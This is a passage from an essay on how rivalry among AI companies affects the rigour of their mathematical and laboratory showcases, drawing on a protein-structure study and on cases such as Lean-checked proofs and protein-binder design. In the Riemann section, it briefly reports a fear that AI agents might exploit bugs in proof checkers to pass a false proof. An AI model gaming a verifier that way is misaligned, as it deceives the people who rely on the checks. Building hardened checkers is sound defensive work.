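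The model also assumes a single race with one winner. Frontier developers compete again every few months, and a company that loses one round can win the next. This lowers the stakes of each round and lets companies punish a rival that breaks an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, merge or agree to take more precautions than they would separately. Such an agreement would be hard to keep if the companies couldn't check each other's precautions.

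With a small change, the model can also describe a race to announce a discovery. Let *s* be the chance that the announced claim is sound. A sound claim is worth 1 to the company that announces it first, and the other company gets nothing. If outsiders expose an error, the company that made the claim loses 0.5. If nobody notices the error, it keeps the full prize. With two companies and *µ* = 1, the equilibrium depends heavily on how many errors outsiders catch:

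| Share of errors that outsiders catch | Chance that the announced claim is sound |
|---|---|
| All | 83% |
| Nine in ten | 76% |
| Half | 17% |

When outsiders miss half the errors, a wrong claim is worth 0.25 on average, so the companies have little reason to be careful. The exact numbers depend on the invented penalty, but rivalry seems to do much less damage to quality where outsiders check thoroughly, which would make independent checking more valuable as competition grows.

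### A test on protein structures

No study has measured these effects across AI companies' showcases. The closest test comes from structural biology. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures used to train AlphaFold. Each structure was the first of its kind in the archive. Scientists had solved them with X-ray crystallography, in which they grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them, and work out the positions of the atoms from the resulting pattern. More time spent on the crystals or the atomic model usually gives a better structure.

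Hill and Stein used predicted citations to estimate how important scientists would have considered each protein before anyone solved its structure. They based the predictions on facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

They also compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins for others to use. These teams care less about being first, and published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for ordinary laboratories. If important proteins are harder to solve, both groups should produce lower-quality structures for them, so any extra drop in quality at the ordinary laboratories is more likely to come from competition.

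| | How Hill and Stein measured it | Important proteins against unimportant ones, ordinary laboratories | Part left after comparison with structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Whether a second team had already submitted the same or a very similar protein when the first team's structure came out | 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, from about 6% | Not estimated |
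| Speed | Time from collecting the X-ray data to submitting the structure | About two and a half months faster | More than four months faster |
| Quality | An index of the detail in the X-ray data, the fit between model and data, and the number of implausible bond angles | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

If quality scores roughly follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.4 standard deviations moves a median structure to about the 34th percentile. Many such structures are still good enough for understanding what a protein does. Drug design requires more detail, and about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures missed a commonly suggested cut-off for it.

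The quality scores are a strength of the study because the archive calculates or checks them, so authors can't inflate them. Hill and Stein also found that senior scientists did lower-quality work on their own more important proteins than on their less important ones, so the result isn't due only to careless scientists choosing important proteins. Larger proteins are harder to solve, but accounting for size shrank the difference in quality by only about a tenth.

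Hill and Stein's direct comparison of structures that had been in a race with those that hadn't gives less support to the claim that competition lowers quality. The raced structures took about five months less but were hardly any worse. Hill and Stein argue that their measure of races is too crude, since a scientist may rush because she wrongly believes she has a rival, or relax because she doesn't know about a real one. This is plausible, but it means the case that competition lowers quality rests mainly on the comparison with structural-genomics groups, who may differ from other scientists in ways the study didn't measure.

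A survey experiment by Hill and Stein supports this explanation. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that a rival was probably working on it said they would finish in 11 months, while those told they were probably alone said 17. The group with a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, with a quality score 3.4% lower. Surveys in other fields, including immunology and condensed-matter physics, mostly gave similar results. However, only about a tenth of the structural biologists contacted replied, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

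Hill and Stein found that later work recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, measured by the best version of each structure that anyone eventually submitted. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually meant starting again with new crystals. They estimate that these repeat structures have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. They don't conclude that science has too much competition overall, because rivalry may also make people work harder and share results sooner.

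### What carries over to AI companies

Hill and Stein say that a field will show the same pattern only if researchers agree on which problems are important, losing a race carries a penalty, and quality comes from steady work rather than sudden breakthroughs.

Famous open problems in mathematics and well-known diseases clearly have the first feature. AI companies probably also suffer when a rival announces first, though a company with many products may lose less than a young scientist whose career depends on one paper.

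The last feature varies between fields. Laboratory biologists can use another month to repeat an experiment or test more controls, so haste should lower quality much as it did for protein structures. In mathematics, extra time can't make a formal proof more correct once Lean has accepted it, but researchers can still use that time to check that the formal statement means what it should, search old papers for the same theorem, and write an honest account of what the AI did. A rushed mathematical showcase is therefore more likely to be wrong about novelty or credit than about the proof.

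The effect is probably not the same size among AI companies. The Protein Data Bank scores every structure by the same rules, so careless work leaves a permanent public record. No archive scores AI showcases, which could make companies less careful than crystallographers. But a large company has more money for checking and a reputation worth billions of dollars to protect. The study also provides no evidence about safeguards against misuse. A weak safeguard could injure people outside the race, whereas a low-quality protein structure mainly wastes other scientists' time.

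Structural-genomics groups were not racing rivals, yet they took about seven months on average from X-ray data to submission, against about 20 months for other laboratories, partly because they seldom stopped to write a paper. An AI company could likewise release its data and methods early, label the result as unchecked, and delay the press release until specialists had looked at it. It would risk a rival getting the headlines first.

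### Four predictions

If these theories fit AI companies, the record should show the following patterns:

1. **Companies will offer more proof where proof is quick.** Most major mathematical showcases should come with a formal proof or a review by named specialists, while many biological ones should appear before any independent laboratory has repeated the work. Equally thorough checking in both fields would count against this.
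2. **Mistakes will gather where nobody checks automatically.** Corrections to mathematical showcases should mostly concern whether the result was new and how much the AI contributed. If formally proved results often turned out to be mathematically wrong, the prediction would fail.
3. **Close races over famous problems will produce more corrections.** The fairest test compares announcements by the same company, as Hill and Stein compared projects by the same scientist. Outsiders examine famous claims more closely, though, so a fair count would need equally close examination of the obscure ones.
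4. **Safeguards that protect customers will survive competition better than safeguards that protect strangers.** When a rival is close, a company should keep its promises about privacy and reliability but be more tempted to shorten tests for dangerous biological abilities or widen access to its less restricted models. A company that tightened those protections in a close race, at a real cost in sales, would be evidence against the prediction.

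## Case histories from mathematics

If the economic models are right, rivalry should do less damage in mathematics than in most sciences. The best-known cases are good evidence of how mistakes come to light, but not of how common they are.

### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced two days later that a version of Gemini had earned the same score.

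The year before, DeepMind had reached silver-medal level with a system that wrote proofs in Lean. The 2025 models wrote in ordinary language, so people had to mark their work. OpenAI recruited three former Olympiad medallists, who marked each proof separately and then agreed on a score. Google DeepMind gave its answers to the contest's coordinators, who used the official marking scheme. Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's team, objected that nobody could claim a medal without that scheme, since losing one point would have meant silver instead of gold. OpenAI had published its proofs, so anyone could mark them again, and its score has stood.

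The companies also disagreed about timing. People involved in the contest said the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until a week after the closing ceremony to publish their results, so that the students would get the attention. OpenAI published on the evening of the ceremony. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind its model, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that an organiser had asked OpenAI to wait until the ceremony was over and that nobody had asked for longer. Hassabis wrote that DeepMind had waited out of respect for the organisers' request to all the laboratories. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI may never have received the full request. It had not joined the scheme in which the organisers marked companies' answers.

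DeepMind waited for official marks, which delayed its announcement by two days and lost it the first headlines. The certificate still covered only the proofs. The organisers said they could not verify how much computing a company had used or whether people had helped.

### Ten solutions that were already in print

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand open problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that records which ones people have solved. In October 2025, Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more.

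Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing", and Weil deleted his post. The correction took days at most because Bloom, who was best placed to spot the error, also ran the website OpenAI had relied on.

Weil probably misunderstood what his colleagues had found, since a deliberate bluff about Bloom's own list would have been foolish. The mathematics was correct, although it was not new as he had claimed. The work was still useful, because a tool that finds forgotten papers can save a mathematician months.

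Another case from the same month showed that a formal proof would not have prevented this kind of mistake. Lean's official timeline lists Erdős problem 707 as resolved in October 2025 with a "vibe-coded" proof, meaning that a language model wrote the code from a person's instructions. Lean verified the proof, but the two mathematicians responsible then found that Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, long before Erdős offered a prize for the problem.

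Record-keeping improved after this. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, began a public list that separates problems an AI solved by itself from those where people helped or someone later found an earlier solution. In January 2026, Storyboard18 reported that independent assessments also distinguished autonomous progress from finding earlier work.

OpenAI was more careful with its next famous Erdős problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model. This time the company gave several mathematicians early access and published their reactions, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a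 famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Mathematicians improved on the result within weeks.

Soon afterwards, a Google DeepMind team announced that its AlphaProof Nexus system had settled nine more Erdős problems. Aaronson noted in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that this system had also written all of its proofs in Lean.

### First Proof

First Proof, which began in February 2026, was designed to remove doubts about novelty. Eleven mathematicians chose ten questions from their own research whose answers they had found but not published. They put encrypted answers online, gave everyone about a week to try the questions, and then released the key. An AI couldn't retrieve a solution from the literature, although it could use published work on related questions.

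OpenAI explained in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had run an internal model on all ten questions. The company first thought six of the answers were probably right, but within a week the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis had persuaded it that one of the six was wrong. Google DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, offered answers to only six of the ten. Most of the experts Google DeepMind consulted accepted all six, though the experts disagreed about one.

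The scores, five for OpenAI and six for Google's Aletheia, are weak evidence of which model was better. OpenAI's staff suggested strategies for its model to retry and, for some questions, picked the best of several attempts, while Google described its agent as working alone. Aletheia's choice to leave some questions unanswered may matter more to mathematicians than its extra point, because anyone given one of OpenAI's ten proofs had about an even chance of studying a wrong one.

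The first round had no common panel of judges, so each company reported the verdicts on its own work. Harvey (2026) added some confusion with the headline *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, since the people who wrote the questions had already solved them. The mathematicians later held a second round, which The Washington Post described as part of an effort to establish the technology's real strengths.

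### Fermat in eleven days

By August 2026, OpenAI had announced ten results, each on a problem with no progress on its main question for at least a decade, and had released the proofs in a form that Lean could check, according to Willison (2026).

Anthropic then took on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with Richard Taylor helping to fix a gap in the first version, but nobody had written a complete formal proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude agents wrote one in a run from 7 to 17 August.

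The method split the theorem into a tree of smaller statements that many agents could prove at the same time. The agents proved 29,500 of these statements and wrote 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, said its researchers had helped build Prove2Me, the platform that kept track of the tree. People outside Anthropic therefore deserve part of the credit.

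Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, to look at the code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he wrote that his own computer ran out of memory and that he told Anthropic he could not comment on the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reported his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

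### A race over moving fluids

The next announcements came from an open race over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had published three results on related equations.

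According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's account, Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and made a breakthrough on 15 August. They then heard a rumour that OpenAI knew of it, contacted the company, and learned that it had a team using a similar approach. By this account, that led Buckmaster to publish in a hurry, and he complained about OpenAI's conduct. Lean can't be used to determine who had an idea first or whether a rumour helped a rival, so the dispute has to be settled from messages and dated files.

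Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reported that despite their hurry, the two mathematicians held back a fourth result because Lean had not finished checking it. They knew that a rival was close and that they might lose credit by waiting. Buckmaster credited the basic programme to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had started it years before.

### 722 papers in one day

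On 21 September OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. Many mathematicians were already angry about how AI companies treated their field. OpenAI approached some leading mathematicians about an advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join, bringing it to nine members. One member, Hairer, stressed in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that its members take no money from OpenAI. The group received over 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians and published its advice on 29 September.

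A week later OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them within 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted 14 more that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they considered normal for advanced research (*On mass-produced math*, 2026).

None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean version. This is weak evidence that mistakes are more common in papers no program has checked. About 55% of all the papers lacked Lean code, so three papers withdrawn at random would all come from that group about 17% of the time. Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which weakens the evidence further because the three cases may not be independent.

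The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns networks where each point gets a colour, and each link has a rule by which the colour at one end fixes the colour at the other. If every rule can hold at once, a computer can find the colouring quickly by guessing one colour and following the links. Khot conjectured that when even a few rules have to be broken, and there are enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a network where nearly all the rules can hold from one where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof also implies that, for many practical problems, any equally fast method that improved even slightly on the standard approximate ones would give a fast method for that whole family.

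Lean accepted the proof, but people have found it much harder to understand. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She described the construction as entirely new and bizarre, and found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Aaronson, who is married to her, wrote the day after the release that people had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs.

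### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from a known estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error is never much more than the square root of *x*. OpenAI's October release had included a weaker bound of roughly *x* to the power 7/8. Ignoring smaller factors, that bound allows an error of about 10¹⁴ in the number of primes below 10¹⁶, while the full hypothesis allows about 10⁸.

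On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The release contained 17 million lines of Lean but no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. It also quotes his remark that the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before, and American law limits what a company may say while it is selling shares, so the share sale is one possible explanation for the constraint.

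Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled the code. By the next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib had certified the result. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks, which follow questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier:

1. The formal statement is right. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had examined, so Alpöge had no chance to write an easier one.
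2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same raw proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's library.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the raw file, which couldn't run any malicious code.

The fourth check addressed a worry that had grown during the year. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel, and that some people feared an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. He had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but he had just written con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

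On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another specialist had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people using AI models had told Vakil of problems in it. Masullo's proof was harder to certify than the much longer one with 17 million lines, because a program can't directly check a proof written in ordinary language.

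Also in November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. This proof also has a Lean certificate, and human experts have gone through and understood it. Anthropic gets some credit for the result, although Physical Superintelligence chose the problem, ran the project and announced the proof.

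### Why rivals supply checkable proofs

In October 2025 OpenAI supported its claim about Erdős problems with a post on X. Ten months later it published Lean code with ten new results. Competition probably contributed to this change, because a proof that anyone can check becomes more valuable once rivals offer one.

Suppose 80% of the proofs that AI companies announce are correct. If formalising a proof is difficult, companies might do it for only 20% of the correct ones. A proof without Lean code would then be 76% likely to be correct. If formalising becomes easy and companies do it for 90% of correct proofs, that figure falls to 29%, because most correct proofs now come with code. The percentages are invented, and the calculation holds only if nobody can formalise a wrong proof. But the example shows how one company's Lean code can make a rival's announcement without code less convincing.

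The rivals' behaviour gives some support to this account. The best evidence is that Buckmaster and Alpöge held back an unchecked result during a race, even though they could have lost credit by waiting. Anthropic worked on a theorem that was already known, which makes sense mainly as a demonstration that its agents can produce enormous amounts of valid Lean.

Two other factors could explain the change. Models became much better at writing Lean during the year, so companies might have supplied formal proofs even without competitors. Mathematicians also demanded formal proofs. AGMAI advised companies to formalise proofs as far as possible, and OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice.

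In October, competition may also have had the opposite effect. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some of its formalisations were incomplete. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A Lean certificate also gives a company less reason to write a readable paper. Alpöge released no paper, and Moshkovitz could hardly read the paper she was given. Competition seems to have raised the standard for correctness in mathematics but done little to improve explanation.

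### What Lean leaves open

Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that doesn't match the original problem. A programmer might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by saying that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a whole number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do no harm, because nobody could prove the statement.

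The work of checking a statement varies enormously. The statement of OpenAI's October result on the primes takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition. The statement in the company Axiom's formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups depended on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all.

Buzzard found that in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code (13%), the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorem, though a reader who saw the words "with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

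A written proof can also differ from its formal version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. The theorem that Lean checked is still proved, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why it is true may be studying a different argument, which nobody has verified.

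Lean also records nothing about how someone found a proof. AGMAI's advice, published as AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), lists what mathematicians would like to know. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and the tally by Leech and colleagues make it possible to compare the October release with that list:

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI provided in October |
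|---|---|
| An archive that no AI company controls | Its own repository on GitHub, while it looks for alternatives |
| The model's name | "Internal frontier model" |
| The prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Both for ten results |
| Time and cost for every result | An average, equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| A formal proof where possible, with its status clearly stated | Lean code for about 45% of the papers, some of it incomplete |
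| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | An overall count: 372 solved or partly solved out of about 4,000 |
| Support for people trying to understand the results | A promise to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes |

This is more than companies had usually disclosed, but it omits much of what a reader would need to judge who deserves credit. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, noted in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that each paper names only "OpenAI" as its author. A reader can't tell which employees worked on a result, or whom to ask about it.

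The amount of human help differed greatly between the autumn's showcases. According to Torres, Quanta contrasted OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of expert guidance. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge as steering the search from a simpler setting and crediting Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Riemann proof is the greater achievement, but someone without Alpöge's training shouldn't expect the same from Claude. The October results may be a better guide to what a model can do alone.

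Costs are easier to estimate, though only roughly. Anthropic reports that the Fermat agents wrote about six billion tokens. These would cost $120,000 at the list price of Opus 5.5, but that figure excludes the tokens the agents read, and Anthropic used a different, internal model. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average October result cost $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI's model also worked on more than 3,600 problems without a result to publish. If those attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each success cost about eleven times as much, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000.

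How impressive a success rate looks also depends on the failures. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Brown admitted that the company had tried other major problems without success, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison noticed that OpenAI did not say how many. Leech and colleagues compared the October figure of about 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The later problems may have been harder, or the company may have chosen the earlier set more favourably. Outsiders would need the list of problems that the model failed to solve to tell which.

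## Case histories from laboratory science

Anyone with a large enough computer can run OpenAI's Lean code, but outsiders can test a claim about a protein or a crystal only if the company gives them enough information. Scientists have criticised Google over a model they weren't allowed to test properly and a list of crystals too long for anyone to test.

### AlphaFold 3 without its code

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* in May 2024 but didn't publish the code, although the journal normally expects authors to share it. Instead, they gave scientists a free website, which didn't let users predict how a protein would bind to their own drug candidates and at first allowed ten predictions a day.

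More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest arguing that ten predictions a day were too few to test the paper's claims or build on them. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who had refereed the paper, said he had asked for the code and never received it. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, gave a commercial reason, saying the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to find drugs. *Nature*'s editors defended the exception partly by arguing that companies pay for most of the world's research and often publish none of it.

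Days later, Kohli promised to release the code within six months, and DeepMind did so on 11 November 2024. Academics could also request the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but only for non-commercial use. By then Baidu, ByteDance and the start-up Chai Discovery had built similar models from the published description, so withholding the code probably protected Isomorphic for only a few months.

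AlphaFold 3's licence still affects what other companies do. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that Anthropic ruled out the model's weights because of the licence when it had Claude design proteins in 2026. Claude used ByteDance's version, among others.

Isomorphic has since become more secretive. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that the company announced a more powerful model but kept it private, leaving academics to guess how it works. A fully open alternative, ESMFold2, followed in the spring. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* (2026) reports that the biologist Sergey Ovchinnikov found its predictions of interacting proteins impressive but not surprising, since Isomorphic and several open-source teams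 had already made similar progress.

### 2.2 million crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 were the most stable. A crystal is stable in this sense if its atoms can't lower their energy by rearranging into a mixture of other compounds. GNoME proposed candidates, and standard physics calculations estimated their energy. A crystal can pass this test and still be impossible to make, or fall apart at room temperature.

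Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed the list in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements unsuitable for batteries. They also objected to the word "materials", which chemists usually keep for compounds with a use.

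Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by all the paper's claims and that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals, which the paper had put at 736. These crystals are good evidence that GNoME can predict stability, but they make up only about 0.2% of the 380,000, and chemists had chosen to make them for their own reasons. Google DeepMind did not answer the complaint about usefulness.

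A companion paper reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, working with Google DeepMind, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the robots had made nothing new. They thought that in about two thirds of the claimed successes, the software had probably mistaken a known crystal, in which two metals share the same positions at random, for a new one in which each metal has its own positions. Gerbrand Ceder, who heads the laboratory, defended the work as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory can do, but accepted that a person could have analysed the samples better. Physical experiments can therefore mislead if nobody with the right expertise checks the measurements closely.

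### A hypothesis about borrowed tails

Co-Scientist, Google's system of agents that propose and rank hypotheses, appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. The team's first account, a preprint from February 2025, described small tests on cells from acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists picked five existing drugs from the system's suggestions, and three of them slowed the cells. The team then asked for compounds that nobody had tried against this cancer. Of the three it tested, only KIRA6 worked, halving the survival of one cell line at a concentration of only 13 nanomolar. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, though, and the team did not test a comparable set of drugs chosen by specialists without the system.

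Gary Peltz of Stanford University compared Co-Scientist's choice of drugs for liver scarring with his own. The system suggested three kinds of drug, and Peltz chose two others. In miniature livers grown from human cells, two of the system's three suggestions reduced scarring and neither of Peltz's did. With only five candidates, both successes would be among the system's suggestions 30% of the time by chance alone.

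The best-known test came from José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London, who study stretches of DNA that move between bacteria inside virus-like shells. The shells need a tail to get into a cell, and they take one from a virus. A given virus's tail fits only certain bacteria, yet the same stretches of DNA turn up in very different species. Penadés and Costa had worked out, but not published, that this happens because the shells can use tails from many different viruses. They put the question to Co-Scientist, which ranked that explanation first after two days.

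*New Scientist* then pointed out that a 2023 paper by the same group, which the system could access, had already reported that the shells take tails. Penadés answered that all the pieces had been published but nobody had put them together. In 2023 his group still believed that the shells could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell.

The answer was unpublished, so Co-Scientist could not simply have retrieved it, and the experts had missed the same step for some time. But the step was short, and the people who wrote the question already knew the answer, so they may have unintentionally included just the background that pointed to it. Google DeepMind also lists Peltz, Penadés and Costa among the project's key contributors. A fairer test would use questions written by scientists who don't yet know the answers and have no part in the project. It would take much longer, because someone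 would then have to do the experiments.

### Claude's binders

Proteins that attach to a chosen target, called binders, are easier to test than hypotheses because a laboratory can measure hundreds of them in the same way. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed binders for 14 of 15 targets.

Amir Shanehsazzadeh of Anthropic chose the targets and wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words, a third of which was scientific guidance. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, then worked for one or two days at a time without further scientific help. They decided where on each target a binder should attach, ran open-source design programs, scored the results and delivered a ranked list of 30 designs per target. Two paid laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

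Adaptyv Bio fixed each design to a sensor and let the target flow over it at five concentrations. A real binder gives a signal that rises in a curve, levels off, and falls when the target washes away. Most plates also carried a known binder to show that the test was working. Twist also ran some of its designs against an unrelated protein. One design seemed to bind a protein from the Nipah virus, but it gave the same signal with the unrelated protein, so Shanehsazzadeh counted it as a failure. Adaptyv says the designs arrived anonymised, so its staff didn't know which Claude model had made which.

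Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound. The two laboratories agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured. Claude itself helped settle the rest, using a rule that Anthropic wrote after the results were in. This made little difference to the total, since Adaptyv's own verdicts give 336 binders (25%). Anthropic published the raw measurements so that anyone can repeat the count.

Computer scores could not have replaced laboratory tests. Claude ranked its designs mainly by how confidently other models predicted that they would bind. The median score was about 0.7 for designs targeting the bacterial protein MBP, almost the same as for those targeting VEGF-A, a protein that helps blood vessels grow. Yet none of the MBP designs bound, compared with 54 of 90 for VEGF-A.

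The publicity claimed more than the technical report. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) says that Claude can design binders "as well as (or even better than) leading human experts". Shanehsazzadeh writes that Anthropic ran no matching campaign with human experts and does not claim that Claude would beat them with the same tools and budget. The announcement also compares Claude's 22% to 35% with a "typical" 10% to 15%, a figure calculated from a public database of designs by people with very different methods and experience.

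The best comparison between Claude and people concerns RBX1, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. In an open competition, 9 of 245 new designs bound RBX1. Of Claude's 90 designs, 28 bound it, although Claude had been able to read the competition's results. Anthropic also had the winning design remade and tested alongside Claude's best one.

Chemists measure how tightly two molecules bind by *K*<sub>D</sub>, the concentration at which half the binders have a target attached. A lower *K*<sub>D</sub> means tighter binding. At concentration *C*, the share of binders with a target attached is *C*/(*C* + *K*<sub>D</sub>). Claude's design had a *K*<sub>D</sub> of 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 45 nanomolar for the winner's. At 10 nanomolar, about 72% of Claude's binders would hold a target, against 18% of the winner's. The real gap may be smaller, since combining all the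 measurements gives 7.0 nanomolar for Claude's design, and the competition had measured the winner's at 26 nanomolar.

Much of the expertise came from people. Claude used only design programs that others had built, and Shanehsazzadeh told Claude in the prompt which programs to consider and how to rank the results. But Anthropic published the prompt, so readers can judge how much help Claude had, which is rarely possible with showcases.

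### Fourteen targets, or 27% of designs?

A company can report how many targets it found a binder for or how many of its designs bound, and the two figures can give very different impressions. If each design has a chance *p* of binding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* designs binds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose 5% of designs bind at each of two companies. If one company tests 10 designs per target and the other tests 100, the first will find a binder for about 40% of its targets and the second for more than 99%.

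Claude usually had 90 tries per target, from three separate campaigns. No single campaign found binders for all 14 targets counted as successes. Mythos Preview's most thorough campaign, with 30 designs per target, found binders for 13 of 15. The total of 14 includes an enzyme for which one design in 30 bound, and it excludes a sixteenth target that clumped together and gave no usable data.

The share of designs that bind depends heavily on which targets a company picks. Half of Claude's binders came from three targets, and without those its hit rate would fall from 27% to 17%. Anthropic chose two targets from recent competitions so that Claude couldn't draw on earlier successes. For those two, 15 of 90 designs bound, also 17%.

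Designs for the same target aren't fully independent. Claude found 12 binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation that several other design teams had failed on. Eight of the 12 were variations on one shape, so they are probably closer to one independent success than to eight.

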